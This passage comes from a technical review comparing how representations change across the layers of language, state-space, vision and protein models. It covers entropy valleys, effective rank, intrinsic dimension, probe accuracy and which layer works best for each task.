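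*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports a similar gap. Probes could read the nesting depth and the innermost open bracket from the residual stream, but removing a few directions from it had little effect. Blocking attention to the position of that bracket sharply reduced accuracy over long distances, which is direct evidence that the model uses that position. The weak effect of removing directions is harder to interpret, because the information may have remained in the residual stream.

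## Surveys of trained language models: encoders, state-space models and hybrids

Several research groups have applied these measurements to every layer of publicly available language models. Their surveys show which depth profiles recur across architectures. But the models also differ in training data, size and number of layers, so a difference between two model families usually has more than one possible cause.

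### Text embeddings from every layer

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, often the average of its token vectors. Search and classification systems usually take it from a model's last layer. Skean and colleagues instead scored the embeddings from every layer on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Nineteen tasks involve classifying texts or rating the similarity of two sentences, and the others involve clustering, reranking and recognising pairs such as duplicate questions. The models included the decoder-only transformers Pythia and Llama 3, the state-space model Mamba, the encoder BERT, and LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 modified to use attention in both directions and trained further to produce embeddings.

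In nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last one. The average gain from using the best layer was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and that layer was often about halfway through the model. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, had already reported average scores for three models:

| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Tasks in which the last layer was not the best |
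|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | 46.9% | 50.9% | 100% |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 49.8% | 53.3% | 96.6% |
| LLM2Vec, 8 billion parameters | 64.7% | 66.8% | 100% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. The Mamba and Pythia models in the table have 24 layers each, so if all layers were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the last layer would still fail to come first in about 96% of tasks. Choosing the best of many layers by their test scores also guarantees some gain. The size of the gain, up to 4 points in this table, is more convincing. So is the tendency of the best layers to lie near the middle, since chance would scatter them over the whole depth.

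### An entropy valley in Pythia but not in BERT

Skean and colleagues tested whether the middle layers also compress the text by measuring prompt entropy, the spread of the token vectors within one text, on Wikipedia articles. In Pythia-410M, entropy fell steeply in the middle layers and rose again towards the output, while in BERT-base it stayed high throughout. The mid-layer dip was deeper in larger Pythia models, up to one billion parameters. It also deepened during training, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to next-token training, partly because an image model trained to predict the next patch has one too.

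Their account of Mamba is inconsistent. In the text, they describe the curves of the 370-million-parameter model as flatter and more uniform than Pythia's. In the caption of the figure comparing all three models, they group Mamba with Pythia as models whose middle layers change markedly, while BERT's remain stable. In an appendix caption, they again describe Mamba as stable. Both descriptions could be true if Mamba lies between the other two, looking stable beside Pythia and changeable beside BERT. The text supports this reading by placing Mamba's compression between Pythia's and BERT's. The claim that BERT compresses little is better supported than the same claim about Mamba.

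*Does Representation Matter?* also compares two models with eight billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Llama 3 tended to be more accurate on subjects with lower entropy in its middle layers, with a correlation of −0.43. Mamba-2 showed no such relationship, but it answered only 26.8% of the questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its accuracy probably varied between subjects mostly by chance, which would hide any link with entropy.

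Averaging across texts can also hide differences between them. In some middle layers of the transformers, the texts split into a high-entropy group and a low-entropy group, while Mamba showed no such split. The researchers checked whether text length, difficulty or overlap with the training data explained the split, and found that none of them did.

### Embedding quality without compression

BERT's middle layers give better embeddings than its last layer, although they hardly compress the text. Mamba's middle layers also give better embeddings than its last layer, and they compress the text less than Pythia's do. Good embeddings at mid-depth therefore do not require an entropy valley. An encoder without one may still have an abstraction stage, but researchers need to look for it with other measurements.

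The evidence for a mid-depth peak in BERT comes from one encoder and may depend on the task. *Enhancing BERTopic with Intermediate Layer Representations* (2025) summarises 2019 experiments by Ma and colleagues in which the upper layers generally gave better embeddings. But middle layers did best on certain probing tasks, such as identifying a sentence's tense or whether its subject is singular or plural.

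A model's embeddings can also be poor in its entropy valley. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) ran MTEB tasks on every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity typically improved in the early layers, worsened or stagnated at about 40–60% of depth, where entropy was lowest or had just begun to rise, and then recovered. They usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. Clustering and reranking scores had no such dip.

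Rizwan and colleagues also gave the models sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared many of the original's words but not its meaning. A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. With averaged token vectors, the success rate often dipped at mid-depth, where linear probes also had the most trouble identifying the input tokens. These results need not contradict the finding by Lad and colleagues that probes read the meaning of a single word best near the middle, because a model could represent individual words well at a layer where it does not yet organise whole sentences by meaning.

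One of the embedding models is a version of Gemma 3 in which every token can attend to the whole text. Its scores dipped similarly, although its entropy stayed roughly constant with depth. Together with the BERT results, this is a strong case for treating quality and compression as separate properties. These results don't settle where the best layers are. Skean and colleagues place them near the middle and Rizwan and colleagues near the end, but the two studies used different models and mixes of tasks. Both found that the last layer is often not the best.

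### How one token can create the valley

The valley may be a poor guide to quality because a single token can produce it. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced it to massive activations on the first token. They ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six decoder-only transformers, including Pythia-410M. At a fixed layer in each model, the first token's vector grew to at least a thousand times its previous length, and entropy dropped at the same point. Layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9.

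The connection follows from the definition of entropy. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the matrix of token vectors then satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. The squared singular values add up to $M + R$. If $M$ is 100 times $R$, one direction accounts for at least 99% of the total and entropy is close to zero, however varied the other tokens are.

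Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this causally in Llama 3 8B by removing the first MLP's contribution to the first token. The massive activation did not form, and entropy stayed near 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. Pythia-410M develops its massive activations in more than one step, and the valley disappeared only when the researchers blocked all of them. Skean and colleagues measured entropy inside individual layers and found that the outputs of attention and the MLPs were only mildly compressed. The marked drop appeared after the layer had added these outputs to the residual stream. This fits the massive-activation mechanism, because a few layers can write a very large value to the stream, which then carries it through the layers that follow.

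Massive activations could also distort text embeddings, because an average over all tokens would consist mostly of the first token's vector. This may have contributed to the mid-depth dip that Rizwan and colleagues found with averaged vectors. It probably doesn't explain the whole dip, since embeddings from the last token alone also stagnated or improved only slowly at those depths. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied only decoder-only transformers, so it remains open whether BERT lacks a valley because it lacks massive activations.

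### Token diversity in 21 models

Hoang and colleagues surveyed state-space models more broadly, comparing nine of them with six decoder-only transformers and six hybrids, mostly with one to eight billion parameters. Their state-space group also includes related recurrent designs such as RWKV-7 and DeltaNet. To measure geometry, they gave every model 2,000-token inputs from seven datasets: two artificial retrieval tasks, two collections of news articles, chat dialogues, scientific papers and government reports.

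The paper measured token diversity with normalised effective rank. For each model, it recorded the highest value at any layer after the embedding and the share of that peak remaining at the output. It also measured diversity at the output after replacing most of the trained weights with random ones generated by three standard recipes. The table gives averages over models and datasets.

| Measurement | Transformers | State-space models | Hybrids |
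|---|---|---|---|
| Peak effective rank | 0.476 | 0.493 | 0.495 |
| Share of the peak kept at the output | 87.3% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| Output effective rank, trained weights | 0.416 | 0.274 | 0.281 |
| Output effective rank, Gaussian random weights | 0.233 | 0.705 | 0.689 |
| Output effective rank, Xavier random weights | 0.073 | 0.654 | 0.633 |
| Output effective rank, Kaiming random weights | 0.100 | 0.663 | 0.627 |

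All three families reached similar peak diversity. State-space models then lost much more of it before the output, and this contrast with transformers held on all seven datasets. Every family kept the least diversity on a task that involves retrieving one value from a long list of random identifiers, where transformers kept an average of 61.8%, state-space models 24.1% and hybrids 33.6%.

Some models differ widely from their family's average. DeltaNet, a recurrent model that corrects stored values instead of only adding to them, kept 93.1% of its peak diversity, and its variant Gated DeltaNet kept 92.2%. Among the transformers, Qwen2.5-32B kept only 63.2%. Hybrids ranged from 15.2% in Falcon-H1 to 82.9% in Qwen3.5-2B. The use of recurrence or attention therefore does not by itself determine whether a model keeps its diversity.

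The fairest comparison is between Pythia and the Mamba models, which were trained on the same text collection and tokenize it the same way. The two Pythia models kept 93.3% and 91.4%, while the four Mamba and Mamba-2 models kept 30.1–36.0%. Training data cannot explain a gap this large. The gap remained in the hybrid version of Mamba-2, which kept 28.9% despite having attention in 6 of its 64 blocks.

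This late loss is not evidence of late sharpening, because a model could make confident predictions with varied token vectors or uncertain predictions with similar ones.

### Trained and random weights

With random weights, the contrast between the families reversed. State-space models and hybrids had three to nine times the transformers' output effective rank. Training raised the average for transformers and lowered it for the other two families, so the late loss of diversity in Mamba comes from training. Hoang and colleagues also construct a theoretical case in which repeated Mamba-2 updates make token vectors more alike, but that case depends on a particular choice of weights.

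The researchers kept the trained normalisation parameters, short convolutions and decay rates in the random models. Under the Gaussian and Xavier recipes, they replaced the token embeddings of state-space models and hybrids but not those of transformers. This difference cannot explain the reversal, because the Kaiming recipe left the embeddings in place in all the families and gave the same ordering.

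Further checks support the result. Hoang and colleagues gave Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B the same treatment, first keeping and then replacing the embeddings, and Mamba had the higher output effective rank in every case. They also built a transformer and a Mamba model from scratch, each with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 components. Without training, the transformer's output effective rank was 0.16–0.27 and Mamba's was 0.91. Some trained models departed from the family pattern. For example, Qwen2.5-32B had a higher output effective rank with Gaussian random weights (0.554) than with its trained ones (0.372).

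Neither architecture nor next-token training alone determines the profile, which depends on how a given architecture learns the task. Each architecture's trained profile was the opposite of its built-in tendency, and Pythia and Mamba ended up with very different profiles after learning the same task from the same text.

### Steadiness and access to answers

At equal depth, the state-space models surveyed by Hoang and colleagues have a lower variation ratio than the transformers, so their representations change more steadily from layer to layer. The ratio is less consistent among the hybrids. Those with 24 layers scored 0.180–0.194, below both other families, while RecurrentGemma, with 26 layers, scored 0.318, within the range of the 24-layer transformers (0.289–0.324).

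The difference between transformers and state-space models depends on the formula used for the ratio. Mamba-2's ratio was 53–58% of GPT-Neo's on the two retrieval tasks, but 82–89% when the researchers averaged squared changes instead of absolute ones. On one input, subtracting the mean token vector reversed the order. The ratio is also averaged over the whole depth, so a low value does not rule out a sharp border between two stages.

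Linear probes gave a more consistent result. The researchers trained them on the last token's vector to predict where in the input the answer was, using two tasks. In one, the model had to find the value for a given key among 35 pairs of random identifiers. In the other, it had to answer a question from 13 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Probe accuracy peaked before the last layer in all 42 combinations of model and task, and between one third and two thirds of the way through the model in 35 of them. The table leaves out Qwen2.5-32B because it is much larger than the other models.

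| Family | Key–value task: best layer | Key–value task: last layer | Document task: best layer | Document task: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 94.2% | 78.3% | 68.2% | 40.9% |
| State-space models | 65.0% | 49.5% | 43.1% | 28.9% |
| Hybrids | 99.0% | 92.9% | 60.1% | 40.4% |
| Chance | 9.1% | 9.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

State-space models did worst when the answer was in the middle of the input. On the document task, their accuracy there was 15.2%, hardly better than chance, compared with 51.7% for transformers and 43.2% for hybrids. In all three families, how easily a probe could read the answer's location peaked well before the output. Architecture therefore seems to have less effect on where this peak occurs than on how much information a probe can recover.

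On the key–value task, probes on the last layer of the hybrid Mamba-2 were right 90.8% of the time, and its token diversity was low. Plain Mamba-2 kept a similarly small share of its peak effective rank (10.0%), but its last-layer probes were right only 55.1% of the time. Attention may account for the difference, since the hybrid's largest single gain in accuracy, 16 points, came at an attention block. In RecurrentGemma, however, the largest gain, almost 58 points, came at a recurrent layer.

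### Reconciling the two surveys

Skean and colleagues emphasise compression in transformers, while Hoang and colleagues emphasise it in state-space models. These accounts appear to conflict largely because they describe different depths. Skean and colleagues report that entropy in Pythia dips in the middle layers and recovers before the output. Hoang and colleagues compare the output with the peak, so a dip between the two would not affect their comparison. Similarly, Mamba can keep its entropy fairly level through the middle layers and still lose diversity near the end.

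The surveys do disagree about Pythia's middle layers, where effective rank shows no valley like the one in prompt entropy. Massive activations could explain this, because squaring the singular values greatly increases the influence of one very long vector. Suppose an input has 2,000 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles and have length 1, except for the first. Each measure can then be expressed as a number of equally important directions:

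| Length of the first token's vector | From prompt entropy (squared singular values) | Effective rank (singular values) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1,690 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 300 |

With a first vector of length 100, prompt entropy indicates almost complete collapse, while effective rank is only about 16% below its maximum. The number of tokens also matters. If the input had 100 tokens instead of 2,000 and the first vector had length 1,000, effective rank would fall to about 2. Skean and colleagues kept Wikipedia passages of 30 tokens or more, so many of their inputs may have been much shorter than those of Hoang and colleagues.

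The two measures also diverge in trained models. In the hybrids Zamba2 and Qwen3.5, Hoang and colleagues found that the version with squared values fell more at blocks with attention than at purely recurrent blocks, while effective rank showed no such difference.

The example cannot show how much of the disagreement over Pythia comes from the formula, because the surveys also used different sizes of Pythia and real token vectors are not at right angles. A direct test would calculate both measures from the same vectors, with and without the first token. If the formula is the main cause, removing that token should eliminate most of the valley in prompt entropy and leave effective rank nearly unchanged.

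### A wider sample of encoders

BERT-base is the only conventional encoder in these two surveys. In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) studied 13 embedding models built on encoders, such as E5 and BGE, 12 built on decoder-only transformers, and 6 ordinary language models. They ran the inputs of 30 MTEB tasks through each model and represented every text by one vector per layer.

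For each layer, they identified the directions in which these vectors vary most. These directions trace a path across the layers, and its curvature is high where the path turns sharply. They also measured how much the set of texts closest to a given text overlaps between adjacent layers, then subtracted the average overlap in the first third of the layers from the average in the last third.

| Model family | Relative depth of greatest curvature | Change in neighbour overlap, early to late layers |
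|---|---|---|
| Embedding models built on encoders | 0.56 | +0.015 |
| Embedding models built on decoders | 0.89 | +0.144 |
| Ordinary language models | 0.78 | +0.121 |

In the encoders, the sharpest turn came near the middle, and neighbourhoods were about equally stable in early and late layers. In the two decoder-based groups, the sharpest turn came later, and neighbourhoods became more stable towards the output. Fine-tuning for embeddings cannot explain this difference on its own, because the decoder-based embedding models were also fine-tuned this way, yet resembled the ordinary language models.

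Next-token training could produce this pattern, but so could the direction of attention, which also differs between the groups. A sharp turn also does not show what a layer computes. The results support a difference in timing between encoders and decoders, but not the claim that encoders lack any particular stage.

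## Intrinsic dimension and layer quality in image and protein models

Image and protein models are a stricter test of the stages than other language models, because their inputs contain no words. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) made the first broad comparison of such models, measuring intrinsic dimension at every layer of several protein models and of iGPT, a family of image models. They also checked which layers placed related proteins, or images of the same kind of object, close together.

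### Three phases in protein models

The main protein models in the study were three sizes of ESM-2, which learns to predict masked amino acids from the rest of the chain. Because proteins differ in length, Valeriani and colleagues averaged each protein's token vectors into one vector per layer. They then applied the two-nearest-neighbour estimator to about 25,000 proteins.

They also measured neighbour overlap, the share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours that stay the same between layers $\ell$ and $m$:

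$$\chi_k^{\ell,m} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{\ell}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{m}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of points and $\mathcal{N}_k^{\ell}(i)$ is the set of the $k$ points closest to point $i$ at layer $\ell$. A variant compares neighbours with labels instead of with another layer. It gives the share of a point's neighbours that have the same label as the point, and it needs no trained classifier.

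In all three ESM-2 models, intrinsic dimension rose to a peak of 20 to 32 in the first third of the layers. It then fell to a plateau of 5 to 7, which lasted for about half of the network, and rose again near the output towards its value at the input. During the peak, about half of a protein's neighbours changed at every layer. On the plateau, the larger models kept more than 90% of the neighbours from one layer to the next. Four other protein models (ESM-1b, ESM-1v, ProtBert and ProtT5) had the same three phases.

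To find out what the plateau represents, Valeriani and colleagues looked at remote homologs, which are proteins with a common ancestor and a similar structure but very different amino-acid sequences. A model therefore cannot match them by sequence similarity. The test set had 10,256 protein domains from 288 superfamilies, and the researchers ignored neighbours from the same close family. The remaining neighbours' overlap with superfamily labels was absent at the input, grew smoothly during the peak, reached about 0.8 on the plateau and fell to 0.4 at the last layer.

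This is useful in practice because biologists find related proteins by searching for nearest neighbours. In ProtT5, a search on a plateau layer was about 6% more accurate than one on the last layer, without further training. The gain is smaller than the fall from 0.8 to 0.4 might suggest, but it was measured on a different model and counts only the single nearest neighbour.

The peak and the plateau also develop at different times in training. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model, the peak was already present after 10,000 steps, while the later layers still resembled those of an untrained network. The plateau fell to low values between 10,000 and 30,000 steps.

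### The image model iGPT

iGPT treats an image as a sequence of pixels and learns to predict each pixel from the ones before it. To keep the sequences short, its developers shrank the images to between 32 and 64 pixels per side and reduced the colours to 512. Valeriani and colleagues tested it on 90,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with 300 photographs from each of 300 classes.

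| Model | Parameters | Layers | Dimension at the first peak | Low point after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | 12 | 20 | 5–7 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 33 | 25 | 5–7 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 36 | 32 | 5–7 |
| iGPT-S | 76 million | 24 | 25 | No second rise |
| iGPT-M | 455 million | 36 | 28 | 22 |
| iGPT-L | 1.4 billion | 48 | 32 | 22 |

In the two larger iGPT models, the intrinsic dimension fell to a minimum at a relative depth of about 0.4, then rose to a second, lower peak near the output. In all three model sizes, an image's neighbours most often shared its class at that same depth. The overlap there was 0.15 in the smallest model, 0.27 in the medium one and 0.35 in the largest, compared with about 0.003 by chance.

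Valeriani and colleagues compare these networks to autoencoders, which compress their input into a short description and then rebuild the input from it. On this view, the layers after the minimum recover the detail needed to identify an amino acid or a pixel, and they group inputs by family or class less well as a result. The comparison fits the largest iGPT model best, since its second half roughly mirrors its first. It fits less well where the dimension hardly falls, since a drop from a peak of 28 to a minimum of 22 is a much weaker compression than in ESM-2.

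### What a peak in masked models implies

Intrinsic dimension peaks in ESM-2, although the model is not trained to predict the next amino acid and every position can attend to the whole chain. A peak therefore requires neither next-token training nor attention restricted to earlier tokens. An early rise and fall in intrinsic dimension looks like a more general property of trained transformers, which would fit both the residual explanation and the general one.

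The last layers are harder to interpret. Valeriani and colleagues attribute the final rise in the protein models' intrinsic dimension to masked training, because the model must recover individual amino acids at the output. But iGPT, which is trained to predict the next pixel, also ends with a dimension near its input value. The protein and image models differ in both data and training objective, and Valeriani and colleagues list both among the possible reasons for the different shapes of their dimension curves.

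Skean and colleagues found fairly level prompt entropy in BERT, which is a masked model like ESM-2. Their result is compatible with the peak in ESM-2 because prompt entropy compares the tokens within one input, while Valeriani and colleagues compared whole proteins.

### Whether meaning peaks with dimension or after it

Although the curves are similar, Cheng and colleagues look for abstract content at the peak in language models, whereas Valeriani and colleagues look for it after the peak.

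The two accounts differ partly because Cheng and colleagues describe where abstract content first becomes available and useful for other tasks, while Valeriani and colleagues describe where it is strongest. In the protein models, overlap with superfamily labels was already growing during the peak in intrinsic dimension. The accounts still conflict, because some of Cheng and colleagues' probes performed best within the high-dimensional phase.

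The kind of data is unlikely to explain the rest. Valeriani and colleagues also ran their method on a language model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, using sentences labelled by sentiment. The intrinsic dimension had three peaks, and the overlap with sentiment labels was highest at the first minimum between them, at a relative depth of 0.3. So one can find content after a peak with their method in a language model too, although this is a single check on one dataset.

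The choice of measurement is a more likely cause. A linear probe can ignore directions that are unrelated to the label, but nearest neighbours depend on distance in every direction. Suppose the means of two classes of text are four units apart along one direction, and the texts in each class are normally distributed along it with a standard deviation of one. A threshold halfway between the means classifies 97.7% of texts correctly, however much the texts vary in other directions.

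If the texts also vary by the same amount in 25 other directions, the average squared distance is 52 between texts of the same class and 68 between texts of different classes, so many neighbours will come from the wrong class. With only five other directions, the averages are 12 and 28, and neighbours match the class far more often. Neighbour overlap would therefore improve as the dimension fell, even though a probe could predict the class equally well throughout.

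The studies also used different vectors: one used the last token's, and the other used an average over all tokens. Running both measurements on the same vectors would show how much of the disagreement is about meaning rather than the choice of vectors. For now, the studies agree that abstract content emerges during the peak and lasts for some layers after it. It is still unclear whether the peak or the minimum is the better place to look for that content.

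### Five vision models

A different comparison seems to support next-token training as the cause of the stages. Skean and colleagues trained probes on each layer of five vision transformers to classify ImageNet images. The supervised ViT learns from labelled images. BEiT and MAE learn to restore masked patches, and DINOv2 learns to give matching representations to altered versions of the same image. AIM predicts each patch from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts each token.

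In ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, accuracy rose through the last layer, and representations became steadily less sensitive to small changes in the image. In AIM, which is autoregressive, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where prompt entropy dipped. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training causes the mid-depth bottleneck, whether the data are words or image patches.

iGPT supports this conclusion, since its best layers for recognising object classes are also well before the output. But five models with one autoregressive example among them are weak evidence for a cause, because AIM differs from the others in several ways:

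- **Size and data.** *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024), which introduced AIM, describes a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 billion images. Most ViT, BEiT and MAE models are far smaller and learned from fewer images.
- **Attention.** Next-patch training has to hide later patches from earlier ones, while the other four models can use the whole visible image.
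- **The work of the last layer.** ViT learns to assign class labels, which is also the test. MAE passes its encoder's output to a separate decoder, which restores the patches and which researchers normally discard afterwards. Its encoder may keep improving because the detailed restoration happens elsewhere.

BEiT is the most useful control, since its masked training resembles BERT's. But masked training does not always make the last layer the best one. In ESM-2, which is also trained by masking, grouping by superfamily declines sharply towards the end. The tests also differ, since the BEiT result uses linear probes and the ESM-2 result uses neighbour overlap. In AIM, the entropy valley and the accuracy peak may have different causes, since massive activations alone can create a valley.

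### Early features in a contrastive model

A stronger objection comes from a model with no autoregressive training. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an image and video encoder from Meta that learns by contrastive training, which gives an image and its caption similar vectors and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. The largest version has 1.9 billion parameters and 50 layers.

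Bolya and colleagues tested the layers on classification, answering questions about images, object detection, depth estimation, tracking and grounding (finding the object that a phrase describes). Intermediate layers did well on all of them, often matching leading specialised models. Performance then dropped quickly towards the output in almost all cases, and the last layer was very poor at grounding. The drop was smaller on tasks that resembled the original training.

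In the same study, DINOv2 did best before its last layer on grounding and on questions about images, and AIMv2, a successor to AIM, did so on grounding, tracking and detection. Skean and colleagues' finding that DINOv2 improves up to its last layer therefore holds for ImageNet classification but not for every task.

Bolya and colleagues also connected a 3-billion-parameter language model to one of three encoder layers and trained the combination on images and text. Higher scores are better in every column, and captioning scores can exceed 100.

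| Encoder layer | Reading text and charts | Questions about images | Captioning | Questions about videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 75.4 | 112.8 | 53.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 115.7 | 54.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 76.5 | 116.7 | 53.7 |

Layer 47's advantage comes mostly from tasks that involve reading text and charts. The last layer is best for captioning, which is close to the encoder's original task of matching images with captions. Layer 47 is three layers from the end, much later than the mid-depth peak in AIM or iGPT. The encoder is therefore a counterexample to the claim that only autoregressive models have their best features before the output, but it does not reproduce the whole mid-depth pattern.

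The last layers seem to convert general features into the single vector that contrastive training compares with a caption. Bolya and colleagues estimate that this conversion takes about six layers in a smaller version of the model. When they added a separate attention block to combine the patches into that vector, the best layer for object detection moved deeper, as would be expected if the block took over some of the conversion.

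They also moved the best features to the end of the encoder by removing its last three layers, attaching a language model and training the whole system to predict text. Afterwards, the encoder's last layer was the best in every category they tested, including grounding, although the training data contained no grounding examples. The training used next-token prediction, but the language model produced the tokens, so the encoder's last layer did not have to.

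### Unfamiliar images and the choice of layer

Another explanation for the decline in late layers is that the test images differ from the training images. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) call this distribution shift the main cause of the decline in vision transformers. A larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* by Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), tested 15 vision models from the ViT, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2 families on 18 datasets.

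Reading the representation somewhere other than the last layer's residual stream improved accuracy more on datasets that were harder for the models, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The improvement was often small on ordinary photographs of flowers and pets, but middle layers clearly did better on Quickdraw, a collection of simple line drawings.

An experiment with damaged images is more convincing than this correlation because it changes only the test images. The researchers trained probes on clean images and tested them on images with added noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the damage increased, the best layer moved earlier. Late layers may depend more on details of familiar images, which would make their probes fail sooner.

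The comparison between model families does not support autoregression as the main cause. The table gives average accuracy over the 18 datasets for models with 307 million parameters.

| Model | Last layer's residual stream | Gain from the best location |
|---|---|---|
| ViT (supervised) | 66.0% | 4.4 points |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | 2.4 points |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | 1.7 points |
| AIMv2 (autoregressive) | 79.4% | 1.8 points |

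The supervised model gained most, whereas AIMv2 would be expected to if autoregressive training pushed good features away from the output. However, AIMv2 was trained jointly with a decoder, which may make the detailed predictions in place of AIMv2's last layer. Odonnat and colleagues also point out that the model families differ in architecture, objective and training data, so they report the differences between them without claiming a proven cause.

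The gains in the table come from choosing both a layer and a component inside it. In 65% of the 270 model-dataset pairs, the best location was inside an MLP, just after its activation function. The residual stream at the end of a layer was the best location in 6%. Choosing the best layer but using only the residual stream recovered 32% of the available gain on average. A falling curve in the residual stream can therefore mean that information is harder to read there, even though the late layers still contain it.

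Under the same method, the best locations in nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families lay at about 50–70% of depth, while in the vision models they were most often in the last layer. This suggests that the usual vision model does differ from a decoder-only language model in this respect, but it does not show which of the many other differences between them is responsible.

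Layer profiles can depend on the course of training as well as on the objective and architecture, so even models of the same design can differ. *Growing to See* (2026) compares ways of training DINOv3-style models by starting with a shallow network and adding layers. With one method, called Stacking, a model's classification and segmentation scores nearly reached their final values by layers 16–18. A model with all its layers from the start kept improving substantially in later layers. In another comparison, depth estimation was best around layers 17–20 and then became worse.

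### The best layer in protein models

Studies of protein models show most clearly how the best layer depends on the task. In *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 15 tasks, fitting simple probes to every layer for 186 combinations of model and task. Nine of the models process the protein chain in both directions, and the other four, the ProGen2 models and ProtGPT2, predict the next token.

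The last layer was best in only 21% of combinations with linear probes and 16% with nearest-neighbour probes. Both rates exceed the roughly 5% expected if all layers were equally good, so the shape of the curves is more informative than this count.

For tasks about single amino acids, such as predicting the local folding pattern or finding binding sites, performance improved through almost all layers. For most tasks about whole proteins, it rose steeply in the first layers, peaked between 10% and 90% of depth, and then declined. Joeres and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' original training, which, like the first group of tasks, concerns single amino acids. When they probed ESM-2 and ProGen2 on the models' own training tasks, the error fell almost continuously with depth.

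*Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language* (Hart, Han et al., 2026) found the same split in ESM-2, ProtBERT and ProtAlBERT. Middle layers outperformed the last layer at predicting a protein's biological process, the reaction an enzyme catalyses or a protein's location in the cell, but not at predicting local folding patterns, which requires a prediction for each amino acid. ProtAlBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so this split does not require separately trained layers.

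Hart and colleagues used the result to save computation. They attached a small classifier to every layer and stopped running the model once a classifier was confident enough. If none was, they used the most confident layer's answer. Accuracy on the three whole-protein tasks was 0.4 to 7 percentage points higher than with the last layer, and the models ran at least 10% fewer layers on average. Earlier work with a similar method on language models had saved computation but reduced accuracy. Experiments that remove layers are needed to show which ones the protein model itself needs.

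A fine-tuning experiment supports the idea that the training objective causally affects which layer performs best. Joeres and colleagues fine-tuned the 150-million-parameter ESM-2 model on six tasks about whole proteins. Performance on each task then generally rose through to the last layer, while the model became worse at restoring masked amino acids. The same architecture could therefore have its best layer in the middle or at the end. Odonnat and colleagues saw the same change after fine-tuning a vision model.

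Whether a model was autoregressive or masked mattered less, and the effect was the opposite of what Skean and colleagues' account suggests. Performance fell less in the last layers of three autoregressive models (two ProGen2 models and ProtGPT2) than in the masked models. The largest ProGen2 model, also autoregressive, behaved like the masked ones. Four autoregressive models are too few to show that masking causes the larger decline, but nothing in these results suggests that the decline requires next-token training.

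Similarity to the original training objective only partly explains which layers work best. Tasks about whole proteins are all unlike that objective, yet their best layers vary widely. The dataset seems to matter more than the exact question. For example, two tasks about a protein's location in the cell, one with two possible answers and one with ten, had almost identical curves (correlation 0.98). Shallow layers did best on datasets of many small mutations of the same protein, perhaps because local sequence context is enough to tell such variants apart.

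Unfamiliar inputs were not a sufficient explanation either. Probes could hardly predict the activity of artificial lysozymes at any layer, but they did about as well on artificial chorismate mutases, another group of enzymes, as on natural ones. The datasets were small, but Joeres and colleagues found that having similar proteins in the probe's own training data mattered more. In vision models, by contrast, the best layer moved earlier as the images became less familiar.

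Joeres and colleagues also tested the proposal by Valeriani and colleagues that a minimum in intrinsic dimension identifies the best layer, and found that it did not hold across their tasks. For most of their datasets, the dimension stayed below 10 at almost every layer, and neither intrinsic dimension nor neighbour overlap predicted which layer would work best. The proposal may still suit broad collections of natural proteins and the search for remote relatives, for which Valeriani and colleagues developed it. For other tasks, researchers have to test the layers directly, although Joeres and colleagues found that 15% of the data was usually enough to find a nearly optimal one.

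## Removing layers from protein, vision and state-space models

Depth profiles describe the vectors at each layer, but they cannot show whether the rest of the model depends on that layer. Researchers can test this by skipping the layer and measuring how much the output changes, as Lad and colleagues did with decoder-only transformers.

If removing a layer causes a large change, the model depended on that layer in some way. A small change is harder to interpret, because the layer may do little or other layers may do the same work. Suppose two layers each write the same feature to the residual stream, and a later layer only needs the feature to be present. Removing either of the two changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the feature. Tests that remove one layer at a time miss such shared work, so researchers also remove several layers together.

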